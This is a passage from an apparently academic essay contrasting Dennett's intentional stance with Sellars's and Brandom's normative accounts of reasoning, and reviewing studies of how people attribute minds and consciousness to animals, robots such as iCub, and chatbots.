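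The chess computer shows why predicting others is not enough for keeping score. Many chess programs choose a move by assuming that the opponent will make her best reply, which is a narrow version of the intentional stance. If she makes a bad reply, such a program only updates its calculation. It comes closer to keeping score when it rejects an illegal move, because it then treats her as not entitled to the move. But it never asks her why she made a move, and she cannot persuade it that it has the rules wrong.

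A dog, too, is only interpreted, and some followers of Sellars think we are just being polite when we say it knows something. McDowell thinks Sellars's view does not require this conclusion. An animal that runs from a predator is responding to what is in fact a reason to run, although it cannot step back and ask whether the reason is good. He reserves the space of reasons for creatures that can ask this, but allows that other animals really have beliefs and knowledge of a different kind.

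By the end of the book, Brandom treats the observer as a participant in the practice. A visitor who wants to understand a foreign community has to decide what its members' claims commit them to, and she must use her own judgement of what follows from what. So, he argues, anyone who interprets people as scorekeepers is also keeping score on them.

### Whether the treatment can be mistaken

If people become reasoners by treating one another as reasoners, it is hard to see how they could treat something as a reasoner by mistake. Villagers might consult an old oak, interpret the rustling of its leaves as answers, draw conclusions from them and complain when two answers conflict.

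Brandom can say that the oak is only interpreted, since it does not keep score on the villagers and nothing they tell it gives it a reason to take back an answer. So the villagers supply all its supposed commitments, and they are wrong if they think it holds them to anything.

The villagers may reply that the oak challenges them by falling silent and withdraws an answer when the wind changes. We can criticise this interpretation, like any other, but only by calling it incorrect, and "incorrect" is a normative word. This would not trouble Brandom, because he never promised to define norms in terms of anything else.

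The villagers' method fails Dennett's compression test if they need a new interpretation for every gust of wind. They should also be able to predict what the oak will do if they tell it that one of its answers was false. How it responds is some evidence about whether it takes part in their practice, but no exact number of failures would settle the question, because people also ignore good objections and we still hold them to what they said.

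Brandom's account may be circular in another way. Treating a speaker as committed looks like believing that she is committed, yet belief is one of the things he set out to explain. *Pragmatics, Pittsburgh style* (2008) includes non-circularity among the aims of the account and asks how far it achieves them. Brandom's defence is that treating someone as committed is a practical attitude. The doorkeeper expresses this attitude by blocking the door, and he need not say anything to himself.

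Laurier accepts that such attitudes do not involve concepts, but argues that they are best seen as intentional. The doorkeeper's attitude is about a particular person and her entry, whereas a door that sticks keeps her out without being about anything. If Laurier is right, Brandom may still explain how conceptual thought develops from something simpler, but he starts from attitudes that are already about something. Laurier thinks this is compatible with Brandom's view that non-conceptual intentionality is derivative. But if the doorkeeper's attitude gets its aboutness from people who have concepts, and those people have concepts only because of attitudes like his, we cannot explain either without assuming the other.

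### McDowell on experience

Sellars held that an observer who reports that something is green must recognise her own reliability. Brandom thinks this was a mistake, because she would then have to reason, "I am inclined to say that this is green, and I am reliable about such things, so it is green." She would be inferring the colour, when she was supposed to just see it. He therefore has a scorekeeper draw the inference instead.

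One of his examples is an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds by looking at them. She distrusts her first impressions and always checks the potsherds under a microscope, but her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks her colleagues can credit her with knowledge before she uses the microscope, even though she would not claim it herself.

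McDowell objects that Brandom overlooks a way one claim can support another without being a premise for it. If someone doubts that a tie is green, its owner can answer, "This is a good light for telling colours." She knew this when she looked at the tie, and her knowledge of its colour depended on it, but she did not infer the colour from it. Her knowledge that she is reliable can support her claim in the same way. So Sellars's requirement does not turn seeing into inferring, and Brandom does not need to attribute the justification to somebody else.

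McDowell thinks this mistake also hides the role of experience. In Brandom's account, seeing the tie causes its owner to say "green", and something else has to justify her report. McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that if the world affects our beliefs only by causing them, it can excuse us for holding them but cannot justify them. He wants the experience itself to be a reason. This would not revive the Given, because on his reading of Sellars such an experience already involves concepts, which people have to learn.

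Brandom has remarked that "experience" is not one of his words. He can reply that the tie constrains what its owner says without any appeal to experience. Her training makes her respond to green things with "green", the word's links to other claims give her report its content, and other people correct her when she gets it wrong. If someone asks how she knows, she can say "I can see it", and a scorekeeper can treat this as another claim and decide whether she is entitled to it.

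This seems enough for the colleagues, who need to know whether to rely on the expert's first impression, but the expert's own position is different. Suppose two women both say that the 9.10 leaves from platform 4, and both are right about such things equally often. One sees the number on the board. The other sees no number, but the words "platform 4" come into her head. A scorekeeper who knows their records can trust them equally. But if the second woman does not know her own record, she has no reason to believe what comes into her head, while the first can look at the board again.

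## Where the two accounts give different verdicts

One day the words "platform 4" may come into the second woman's head when the train leaves from platform 6. Someone who has been using her to find trains will then trust her less, while someone who treats her as a partner in reasoning will tell her that she was wrong and ask what made her say it.

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates this contrast in *Intention* (1957) with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the man's list says butter and his basket contains margarine, he took the wrong item. If the detective's list says butter, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it. Dennett's observer is much like the detective, except that she writes her list beforehand. If the shopper takes margarine when her list says butter, she should correct her list,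 whereas a partner in reasoning may tell him to put the margarine back.

### How deep the difference goes

Dennett also tells the observer to work out what the system ought to believe and do, so the contrast may look shallow. Brandom, in *Week 12 Notes* (2018), written for a seminar, separates two senses of "intentional explanation". In a normative explanation, we say what someone ought to do, given his beliefs and aims. To predict what he will do, we must also assume that he will do what he ought.

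Suppose Tom believes that the last bus leaves at 11.40 and wants to catch it. He ought to leave the pub by 11.30, so we predict that he will. If he is still there at 11.45, an observer may suppose that somebody has offered him a lift or that he lost track of the time. If she supposes that he lost track of the time, she finds fault with Tom, as a friend would, rather than with her own view of what he believes and wants.

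An observer taking the intentional stance chooses between explanations of Tom's behaviour by asking which will help her predict what he does next week. A friend who reasons with Tom might tell him, "You've missed your bus." If Tom replies that the timetable has changed and the last bus now leaves at midnight, the friend has to consider whether he was wrong about the bus himself. The observer can just note that Tom believes the last bus leaves at midnight. The deeper difference seems to be that the observer risks being wrong only about Tom, while the friend may also have to revise his own beliefs about the timetable.

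The accounts also differ on what makes something an error. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett describes an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and makes a mistake if it accepts a worthless metal slug. Someone then moves it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight as American quarters. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that natural selection gives our inner states their functions in a similar way, and that no deeper fact determines what they are about.

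Brandom could accept this about the machine, because its owners decide which coins it should take. A Panamanian shopkeeper also has to take the right coins, but he can ask why he should refuse American ones and may persuade his employer to change the rule.

### Verdicts on five cases

| Case | Dennett's account | Sellars's and Brandom's account |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely a believer, since the intentional stance adds little to knowing how someone set it | Not a reasoner, since it responds to temperature but infers nothing |
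| Chess computer | A believer about chess, since looking for the best move predicts its play | Only interpreted, since it cannot defend or withdraw a claim |
| Ape | A believer about many things, since the stance predicts it in many situations | Not a full reasoner, since nobody can ask it for its reasons |
| Small child | A believer, with allowances for what she has not learned | Becoming a reasoner, since adults ask her for reasons and teach her to give them |
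| Adult | A believer about nearly everything that concerns him | A reasoner, who can answer challenges and make them |

The two accounts agree about the adult and nearly agree about the thermostat. According to *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, we can describe almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires, so a being has full intentionality only if we could not make sense of its practices any other way. Brandom adds that a thermostat's responses mean nothing to the thermostat, though they can mean something to us.

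The two accounts disagree most about apes. Dennett has no reason to draw a sharp line between an ape and a two-year-old, because an observer predicts both by asking what they want and what they have noticed. For Sellars, the line matters a great deal, even though the child may not yet be any better than the ape at explaining herself.

### Hurley on islands of reasons

In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can act for its own reasons without conceptual thought, by which she means the ability to take information apart and use the pieces in any context. A monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, might work out that A dominates C. If it could not reason in the same way about which of three trees had the most fruit, it would lack the general concept but would still have a reason to avoid A. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical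 rationality".

She sets two conditions for acting for a reason. One is that the animal's behaviour depends on both its aims and its perceptions, so that it can try different means to the same end. Rats keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if doing so makes the experimenter withhold it. But they press a lever less once pressing it no longer brings food. On this evidence, only the lever pressing is an action.

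The other condition is that the animal can make mistakes. Hurley thinks a thermostat doesn't meet this condition, although it adjusts its output to reach a target. If the room stays at 18 degrees, nothing in the thermostat's own dispositions determines whether it has failed to reach 20 or succeeded in reaching 18. An animal controls its behaviour in more complex ways, and its evolutionary history gives that behaviour functions. She thinks this complexity and these functions together can make an act the wrong means to one end rather than the right means to another. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but points out that the same problem arises for people, since someone who makes an inference about rank but not about fruit might be following a rule that covers only rank.

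Hurley's main example is a chimpanzee called Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen showed Sheba two dishes of sweets, gave another chimpanzee the sweets in whichever dish Sheba pointed to, and gave Sheba the rest. Sheba kept pointing to the fuller dish and so got fewer sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When the sweets returned, she pointed to the fuller dish again. Hurley suggests that the numerals gave Sheba access to a reason that she could not act on when she saw the sweets.

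Perhaps Sheba understood the rule all along and the numerals only made it easier to resist pointing at the sweets. Boysen and colleagues later tested five chimpanzees with sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. Since a numeral is not tempting, one might expect the sweets to be even harder to resist than when both dishes held sweets. But three of the chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, while the other two did no better than chance. This mildly supports Hurley's explanation. Five animals can't settle the matter, but she says her argument needs only the possibility that her explanation is right.

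Sheba is also an awkward case for Dennett's observer. An observer who ascribes to Sheba a desire for more sweets and an understanding of the rule will correctly predict her choices between numerals but not her choices between sweets. Early tests of what chimpanzees know about other minds gave similarly mixed results. A low-ranking chimpanzee more often went for food that a dominant rival had not seen the experimenters hide. But when someone switched two boxes while a helper was away, and the helper then pointed to the wrong one, chimpanzees still followed the helper's advice. Hurley speculates that they may take account of what others have seen when competing for food but not when cooperating. An observer who ascribed to them a general grasp of what others know would wrongly expect them to ignore the helper's advice.

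### A Sellarsian reply

A follower of Sellars can accept all these results and still deny that Sheba has reasons in his sense. Brandom holds that people can give and ask for reasons for actions only if they have a broader practice of giving and asking for reasons. We can explain why it was sensible for Sheba to choose the smaller numeral, but she cannot offer that explanation as her reason or consider an objection to it. Having a function is also not enough to have reasons. A heart that beats irregularly is malfunctioning, but we don't think it acted for a bad reason.

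Hurley can answer the point about the heart, because she requires flexible behaviour as well as a function. She also thinks the reply models all reasons on reasons for belief, when reasons for action are more basic. People's reasoning can depend on context too. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Between 90 and 95 per cent of people get this wrong, but they do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement.

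However, someone who chose the wrong cards can listen to the explanation and see why the 7 mattered. Boysen could not give Sheba such an explanation, and instead improved Sheba's choices by changing what was in the dishes. An ape may therefore have reasons for what it does without being answerable for them. Hurley distinguishes a thinner and a richer sense of "having reasons", so the two sides need not disagree about Sheba if each says which sense it means.

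Some philosophers in the Sellarsian tradition allow for something in between. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes Carl Sachs's idea of "habitual normativity", perceptual norms that reside in bodily habits. On his view, perceivers are responsible to the world as well as to one another. An animal could then be wrong about the world even though nobody could reason with it.

Small children make it harder to draw the line by testing behaviour. In one experiment, a child pointed to one of two boxes. The experimenter kept the chocolate if it was in that box, and the child got it if it was in the other. Even once the boxes had windows that only the child could see through, children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. In a later study, three-year-olds did better when they pointed with an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, although not on the first try. The children behave much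 like Sheba in these tasks, but their parents will soon be asking them why they pointed to that box.

### Strawson on resentment and management

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson describes two attitudes we can take towards people. If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but contempt gives the victim a reason to resent him. We take the participant attitude towards someone when we are open to feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness towards them. When we take the objective attitude, we see the person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train.

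"He didn't see your hand" excuses what the man did, but we can still resent him for other things. Other pleas invite us to see the man himself differently. An Open University course on the paper explains that Strawson divides these into pleas for people who were temporarily not fully responsible when they acted and pleas for people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as a child or an addict. Strawson also thinks we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement, but not for long.

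Strawson says that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we may fight or negotiate with him but cannot quarrel or reason with him. The intentional stance differs from this objective attitude, though his description makes them sound alike. We can take the intentional stance with either the objective attitude or the participant attitude, which involves feelings such as resentment and forgiveness. A negotiator who wants to free some hostages may regard the kidnapper only as a danger to manage, and she will think constantly about what he believes and wants. A married couple also use beliefs and desires to predict what each other will do, while still resenting and forgiving each other.

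The participant attitude also covers more than asking for reasons. It includes resentment and gratitude, which respond to how others regard us. A mathematician can show a stranger the error in his proof without caring whether he has any goodwill toward her, so someone could be answerable for a claim in a conversation that has little to do with resentment. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, notes that philosophers widely consider Strawson's account of the attitude incomplete, and he tries to make it more definite.

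Strawson thought that parents could not take either attitude purely towards a small child. They have to manage her, but she is gradually becoming someone who can resent and be resented, so they compromise and increasingly treat her as a participant. Adults treat her as slightly more of a participant than she is, which helps her become one. Sellars gives a similar account of a child's first words. Boysen could treat Sheba this way too, but she would have less reason to expect it to work.

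### What Dennett requires of a person

Dennett took up Strawson's distinction in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). Some philosophers feared that if science could explain every human movement mechanically, nobody would be responsible for anything. Dennett replied that we can know how a system works and still take the intentional stance towards it. Holding someone responsible requires that stance, because we cannot blame him without supposing that he had beliefs and aims, but the stance is not enough for blame. A hunter who expects a deer to avoid the path where it smelled him yesterday treats it as rational but does not think it owes him anything.

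In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett asks what else a person needs. He discusses six conditions that other philosophers had proposed:

- A person is rational.
- We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to a person.
- Whether something is a person depends partly on the attitude that others take towards it.
- A person can take the same attitude in return.
- A person can communicate in words.
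- A person is self-conscious in a way that other things are not.

Dennett thinks an intentional system meets the first three conditions. To return the attitude, it must also have beliefs or desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Dennett calls such a system a second-order intentional system.

His example is a dog that wanted the chair her owner was sitting in. She scratched at the front door, and when her owner got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. Perhaps she believed only that he gets up when she scratches at the door. That requires no beliefs about his mind, whereas the more natural explanation, that she wanted him to believe she wanted to go out, does.

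An observer can always add more levels. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog essay, reports the philosopher F. C. Young's objection that the stance provides no rule for where to stop. A sensible rule is to add a level only when it helps us predict something new. If the dog also got her owner out of the chair by fetching her lead or staring at an empty garden, one learned trick would no longer explain her behaviour.

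Dennett places language higher still. He follows the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that someone who means something by a remark intends her hearer to recognise what she intends. Self-consciousness comes last, because it involves treating oneself as one treats others in conversation, for example by asking oneself for reasons. Dennett says that only someone who can take part in giving reasons can be argued into or out of a course of action. If someone cannot listen to reason about something, we cannot hold him responsible for it.

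This brings Dennett close to Brandom, although he is describing what a person needs, not what every believer needs. A chess computer can therefore have beliefs without being a person, and so perhaps can Sheba. Dennett also doubts that the six conditions are sufficient for personhood. He regards personhood as an ideal that people only approximate, and he thinks any threshold would be arbitrary. Doubt about whether someone is a person is greatest when they have done wrong. Evidence that they knew it was wrong and freely did it anyway helps show that they are to blame, but it may also make us question whether they are rational enough to be a person.

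### Attempts to join the accounts

In *The Evolution of "Why?"* (2010), an essay on Brandom's *Making It Explicit*, Dennett presses Brandom on how creatures came to ask one another for reasons. He wants to know how natural selection could have produced the community Brandom starts from, whose members already correct one another.

Dennett thinks there were reasons long before anybody could state them. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that it will get more food from its foster parents. The chick knows nothing about this, but its ancestors survived because they did the same. People later learned to notice such reasons, express them and ask one another for them.

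Brandom replied in the same collection, and *Week 12 Notes* describes how he compares such theories with his own. He groups accounts of norms into those that appeal to social interaction and those that appeal to selection. He illustrates selection with a sieve that lets only small marbles through. If all the small marbles are black and all the large ones white, only black marbles get through, but the sieve has still sorted them by size. Similarly, natural selection might favour a frog's tongue movement because it catches food, even if everything the frog catches is also small and dark. This gives Dennett a partial answer to which belief to ascribe to the frog.

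Dennett's account of how the practice of asking for reasons evolved does not explain when we should start asking something for reasons. Brandom says that to interpret someone in normative terms is to treat him "as one of us". He thinks that whether we can interpret someone at all is a more or less empirical question, but that deciding to include him is only partly like having enough evidence for a factual claim. Dennett thinks success can justify taking the intentional stance, so a large part of the disagreement remains even if he is right about how the practice evolved.

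Hill and Rubin think any account of norms has to explain how norms change, and that theories based on evolution have a built-in answer. But they also quote Schroeder, who supports such a theory, as saying that its reliance on evolution is its "greatest present difficulty". Natural selection is slow, but norms can change quickly, as when a railway changes its ticket rules overnight.

Cash (2000), in *Intentionality in Action*, combines the two approaches by using them for different purposes. He holds that when we ascribe an intention to someone as his reason for acting, we are also entitled to expect him to live up to it. For example, if Tom tells his wife that he intends to catch the 11.40 bus, she can complain when he doesn't. Cash uses natural selection to explain the origin of such practices, arguing that they helped the groups that shared them to survive, but he says that this explanation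 does not justify the norms. Separating the two questions is sensible, since Tom's wife could not work out whether he broke a promise from a history of how promising evolved.

Davidson joined prediction and criticism in another way. He held that rationality is constitutive of having beliefs, so nothing could have beliefs without being largely rational. Davidson's interpreter meets a stranger whose language she doesn't know, and has to work out what his words mean as well as what he believes and desires. Like Dennett's observer, she assumes that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. If her interpretation makes nearly everything he says absurd, she has more reason to reject the interpretation than to conclude that his beliefs are absurd. She uses the same standard to predict him and to recognise his mistakes.

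Fodor and Lepore question whether ascribing beliefs is normative in itself, as Davidson and Dennett suppose. An interpreter may need to assume that a stranger is rational to learn his language, but it does not follow that the stranger must be rational to have beliefs. Davidson's view is more plausible for extreme cases than for ordinary slips in reasoning, since it is hard to say what a man believes about a sum of money if he accepts every claim about it and also the opposite claim.

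In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson goes further and argues that only creatures with language have beliefs. He considers a dog that barks up an oak after the cat it was chasing has slipped into a maple. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, but Davidson asks whether it also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. He does not see how we could tell. He also argues that to have a belief, a creature must understand that beliefs can be false. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, and Davidson takes this surprise to involve the thought that his earlier belief was wrong. He thinks people get this idea of error from interpreting one another's speech.

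Hurley denies that a creature must interpret others before it can act for reasons. Davidson seems right that the man can reflect on his mistake in a way a dog cannot, but the man could also just look in his other pocket. A dog that finds no cat in the oak and runs to the maple has corrected a mistake about the cat, even if it has never thought about its own beliefs.

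## How people respond to machines that seem intelligent

Davidson doubted that a dog could believe that a cat was in an oak, but most people watching the dog would say that it did. Psychologists have studied when people attribute mental states in this way, and to what. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Viewers tended to describe the shapes as characters who chased and fought one another.

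These viewers knew they were watching shapes, and they had nothing to gain by predicting what a triangle would do next. Their responses show that people readily describe movement in terms of aims and feelings, but not that they do so in order to predict, as Dennett's observer does, or that they would stand by their descriptions if asked. The same two doubts apply to later work on robots and chatbots.

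### A robot at the card table

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, set out to measure the stance with a questionnaire. They made 34 stories about a humanoid robot called iCub, each told in three photographs. In one, iCub is playing cards. Its opponent looks away, and iCub leans towards his cards, then sits back. Participants moved a slider between two explanations, that iCub was trying to cheat and that it had briefly lost its balance.

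The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, had an average score of 40.73 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). The averages for individual stories ranged from about 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 27 (30.3 per cent) had an average above the midpoint. Individual answers tended towards one end of the scale or the other, so the overall average mostly reflects a mixture of definite answers in both directions rather than indecision about iCub.

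Marchesi and colleagues conclude only that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot, and their results support this. Their finding that the average score is significantly above 0 adds little, however, because no score could be below 0 and even occasional mental explanations would have raised the average.

They also report no difference between stories with and without people in them, but their analysis checked whether scores on the stories with people rose and fell together, not whether those scores were higher. In their published averages for each story, the 13 stories that show iCub with one or two people average about 50, and the other 21 average about 35. Eight of the nine stories that scored above the midpoint had a person in them. The explanations offered to participants also differed from story to story, so the people in the photographs may not be the cause of the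 difference, but it is worth testing directly.

The questionnaire has no human comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it very strange because motor calibration doesn't explain a person's movements. They describe an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by asking people to explain the same acts, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning it, performed by either a person or a robot. People gave very similar explanations for both, but were less confident about the robot. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) reports two further studies that developed a successor to the questionnaire. The new version still asks participants to compare a mental description with a mechanical one.

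### What prompts people to ascribe a mind

Dennett recommended the intentional stance for chess computers because they were too complex to predict in any other way. *A Pragmatic Approach to the Intentional Stance* (Papagni and Koeszegi, 2021) compares experiments on robots and on-screen characters to identify more precisely what makes people ascribe intentions.

People ascribe intentions more readily to things with a human-like face or body, but they also do so to things that have neither. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes an experiment in which Terada and colleagues explained Dennett's three stances to participants and asked which they preferred for a motorised wheelchair. Participants preferred the intentional stance when the wheelchair reacted to events rather than repeating the same movement.

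Pantelis and colleagues also used moving shapes, but each shape was an independent agent in a simple virtual world. People judged what a shape was doing, such as attacking another or fleeing from it, and they were mostly right and mostly agreed with one another. In a second study, they did better with shapes whose behaviour had adapted to their surroundings. These studies are closer to Dennett's concerns than Heider and Simmel's film is, because the judgements could be wrong. But they show that people interpret rational agents more accurately, not that rationality makes people ascribe a mind in the first place.

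A computer game provides more direct evidence. Its human mercenaries hunt the player, but when the mercenaries enter water, they stop fighting and don't try to protect themselves. The game also has mutated monkeys that avoid water, where they would drown. Papagni and Koeszegi report that the monkeys seem more intentional than the mercenaries, although they look less human.

The task also affects how people respond. In a brain-imaging study, Chaminade and colleagues had people play rock, paper, scissors against a human, a robot that supposedly had a strategy, and an opponent that chose at random. Some brain areas that people use to think about other minds responded only to the human. Thellman and colleagues suggested that the game was too simple, since it gives players little strategy to think about. In a later study involving competition, Abu-Akel and colleagues found activity in such areas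 even when the unseen opponent was a computer.

Papagni and Koeszegi conclude that the main trigger is behaviour that conveys "contextual, pro-social rationality". Their evidence supports "contextual" better than "pro-social". The monkeys do nothing for the player's benefit, and some of the shapes in the Pantelis studies attack each other. Perhaps the behaviour only has to make sense as a response to somebody else, which would also fit the higher scores for iCub in company.

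An observer also has to recognise the behaviour as rational. When AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, because hardly any human would have played it. They saw its purpose only later, when it turned out to be a winning move. A machine that acts more rationally than its observers can follow may therefore look broken at first.

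### Beliefs without rationality

Datteri argues that the robot studies test whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them, which Dennett's intentional stance also requires.

Datteri imagines a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. Two observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most rational. The second relies on a rule that when the robot wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes the docking station is. Both predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. But the second observer may also have other rules, such as that the robot turns full circle and stops in some conditions, and she need not consider any of them rational or irrational. Datteri suggests calling her attitude a "mentalistic design stance".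 He thinks ordinary people may well take it towards robots, since they know that somebody designed them.

People can assume that a machine is rational without ascribing beliefs or desires to it. An engineer may expect a system to do whatever best keeps a room at 20 degrees, without supposing that it wants the room to be warm.

The iCub questionnaire can't distinguish Datteri's two observers. Two participants may both answer that iCub was trying to cheat, but one may expect it to cheat sensibly, leaning over only when its opponent looks away, while the other expects it to lean over at any moment. Datteri also doubts that participants who choose the mechanical answers avoid attributing mental states to iCub. One such answer is that iCub tracked a girl's hand movements, and something that tracks a hand seems to have an inner state that is about the hand.

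Dennett could reply as he did to Skinner, by changing the situation. If somebody leaves a bin in front of the docking station, the first observer will expect the vacuum cleaner to go round it, provided there is room. The second observer can predict the turn towards the kitchen, but she needs another rule to predict what the vacuum cleaner will do at the bin.

Gergely and colleagues ran a similar test on twelve-month-old babies in 1995. The babies repeatedly watched a ball travel along a curved path. For one group, the ball had to go round an obstacle. For the other group, the obstacle stood behind the ball, so the detour was pointless. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Babies from the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it went straight, which they had never seen it do. They seem to have expected it to take the shortest available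 route.

Datteri suggests adapting such tests for robots, which would be a clear improvement on asking people to choose between descriptions. He also thinks the experiment tests both whether babies ascribe mental states to the ball and whether they assume it is rational. But by his own distinction between the two, a baby might expect the ball to take an efficient route without ascribing any belief to it, so the result is better evidence that babies assume rationality than that they ascribe a mind.

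### What people say about chatbots

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have led researchers to ask people about consciousness as well as belief. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) studied whether people think these programs have subjective experiences, such as feelings and sensations. According to Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the researchers explained consciousness to participants and asked how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two thirds gave an answer above zero.

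These two thirds include anyone who thinks there is even a one per cent chance that ChatGPT feels anything. If all two thirds had answered 5 per cent, the average for the whole sample would have been little more than 3 per cent. The result therefore shows that most participants did not rule out experience. However, TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* reported the figure, 67 per cent of 300 people, as the share who believed that ChatGPT could reason and feel.

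People who used chatbots more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Using a chatbot might change people's views, or people who already held such views might enjoy using it more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people through four weeks of use and varied how strongly the AI models sought a relationship with them. Users saw the relationship-seeking models as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and their beliefs about AI consciousness in general shifted over the four weeks. This makes it more likely that use has some effect on people's views.

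The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) held seven rounds of its international survey, Global Dialogues, with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. When asked, 36.3 per cent said they had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, gives the sample for this question as 1,023.

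The question covers two experiences, so someone who once felt that a chatbot understood her bad day could say yes without ever thinking it was conscious. Even those who said yes because it seemed conscious may not have believed that it was, just as a stick in water seems bent to people who know it is straight. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* nonetheless says that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. Shevlin paraphrases this more strongly, saying that about a third had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

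CIP also asked what would convince people that an AI was conscious. Spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity would at least somewhat convince 58.3 per cent, and learning over time would convince 54.3 per cent. Only 36.5 per cent chose statements of empathy. CIP concludes that adaptive behaviour influences people much more than programmed sympathy does.

But people may not know what influences them. When CIP asked what an AI had done to give the impression of understanding or consciousness, 49 participants agreed with the answer that it had slowly changed its tone, and 39 agreed with "When he says he understands human feelings". *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey of people judging chatbot dialogue, in which emotional expression and self-reflection made a chatbot seem more conscious than apparent knowledge did, although a cue that raised one person's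 estimate could lower another's. CIP says that people's stated preferences don't reliably predict when they will attribute consciousness.

The survey also found large differences between regions. In Arabic-speaking regions, 93 to 100 per cent agreed that AI would always be a well-oiled machine to them and that they did not believe in its consciousness, compared with 19 to 22 per cent in Southern Europe. The rounds listed in CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* had roughly a thousand participants each, so some regional groups may be too small for the exact percentages to be reliable. Still, the differences are a reason not to treat the answers of 106 Italian speakers about iCub as typical of everyone.

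### Attachment and sincere belief

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 43 per cent agreed that "AI understands me as a person", 36 per cent agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and about 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend. Such users make up 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet, so the 43 per cent are about 12 per cent of that larger population.

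It is hard to tell how literally they meant these answers. Shevlin calls an ascription "ironic" if the speaker does not intend it literally, as when a reader worries about what a character in a novel wants, and "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely endorse it on reflection. He thinks many users of AI companions are at least partly playful, or unsure how seriously to take what they say.

Datteri credits Thellman and Ziemke with a similar distinction in robotics, between the mental states people attribute to robots and those they believe robots have. *The Embodied Hijack* reports that a systematic review found people consistently ascribed beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. They did so most reliably when the system produced language and its responses depended on what they said.

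This gap between words and beliefs does not matter to the station clerk, who only wants to predict the travel program's advice. But people's feelings may be sincere even when their ascriptions are not. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that users of digital companions formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. In the American survey, 38 per cent agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. So a person may have some of the feelings towards a chatbot that belong to Strawson's participant attitude and still tell a researcher that it is only a program.

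### Choosing a stance or reacting

People often seem to treat something as a rational agent without deciding to, although Dennett's description of the intentional stance begins with that decision. Papagni and Koeszegi call the stance a strategy that people adopt "consciously or not" and suggest that it may be the default whenever behaviour looks human enough.

Some evidence concerns reactions too quick for deliberation. Wiese and colleagues asked participants to tell apart two signals that could appear to the left or right of a robot's face, while the robot looked one way or the other. People's attention tends to follow another person's gaze, and it followed the robot's gaze more strongly when the experimenters had encouraged participants to see a mind behind it, for example by saying that a human controlled the robot. The effect depended on what participants had heard beforehand, so even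 a fast, involuntary reaction depends partly on what people believe. Datteri adds that the experimenters did not check whether participants had actually come to see the robot as intended.

People's thoughts before they meet a robot may also affect how they explain its behaviour. Bossi and colleagues measured participants' brain activity at rest before introducing them to a robot. Those who showed signs of thinking about other minds were later more likely to explain the robot's behaviour mechanically. The researchers suggest that thinking about people may have made the robot seem more different by contrast.

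Dennett can accept that people take the intentional stance automatically. A cyclist who slows down when she sees a driver glance at a parking space has predicted what the driver will do, even if she never put it into words. Dennett's account depends on whether such ascriptions help people predict behaviour, and most of these studies don't measure that. In the iCub questionnaire, people explain behaviour they have already seen, and in the chatbot surveys they give opinions. The Pantelis experiments check people's judgements against the facts, but they test whether people can identify what a shape is doing, not whether they can predict what it will do next.

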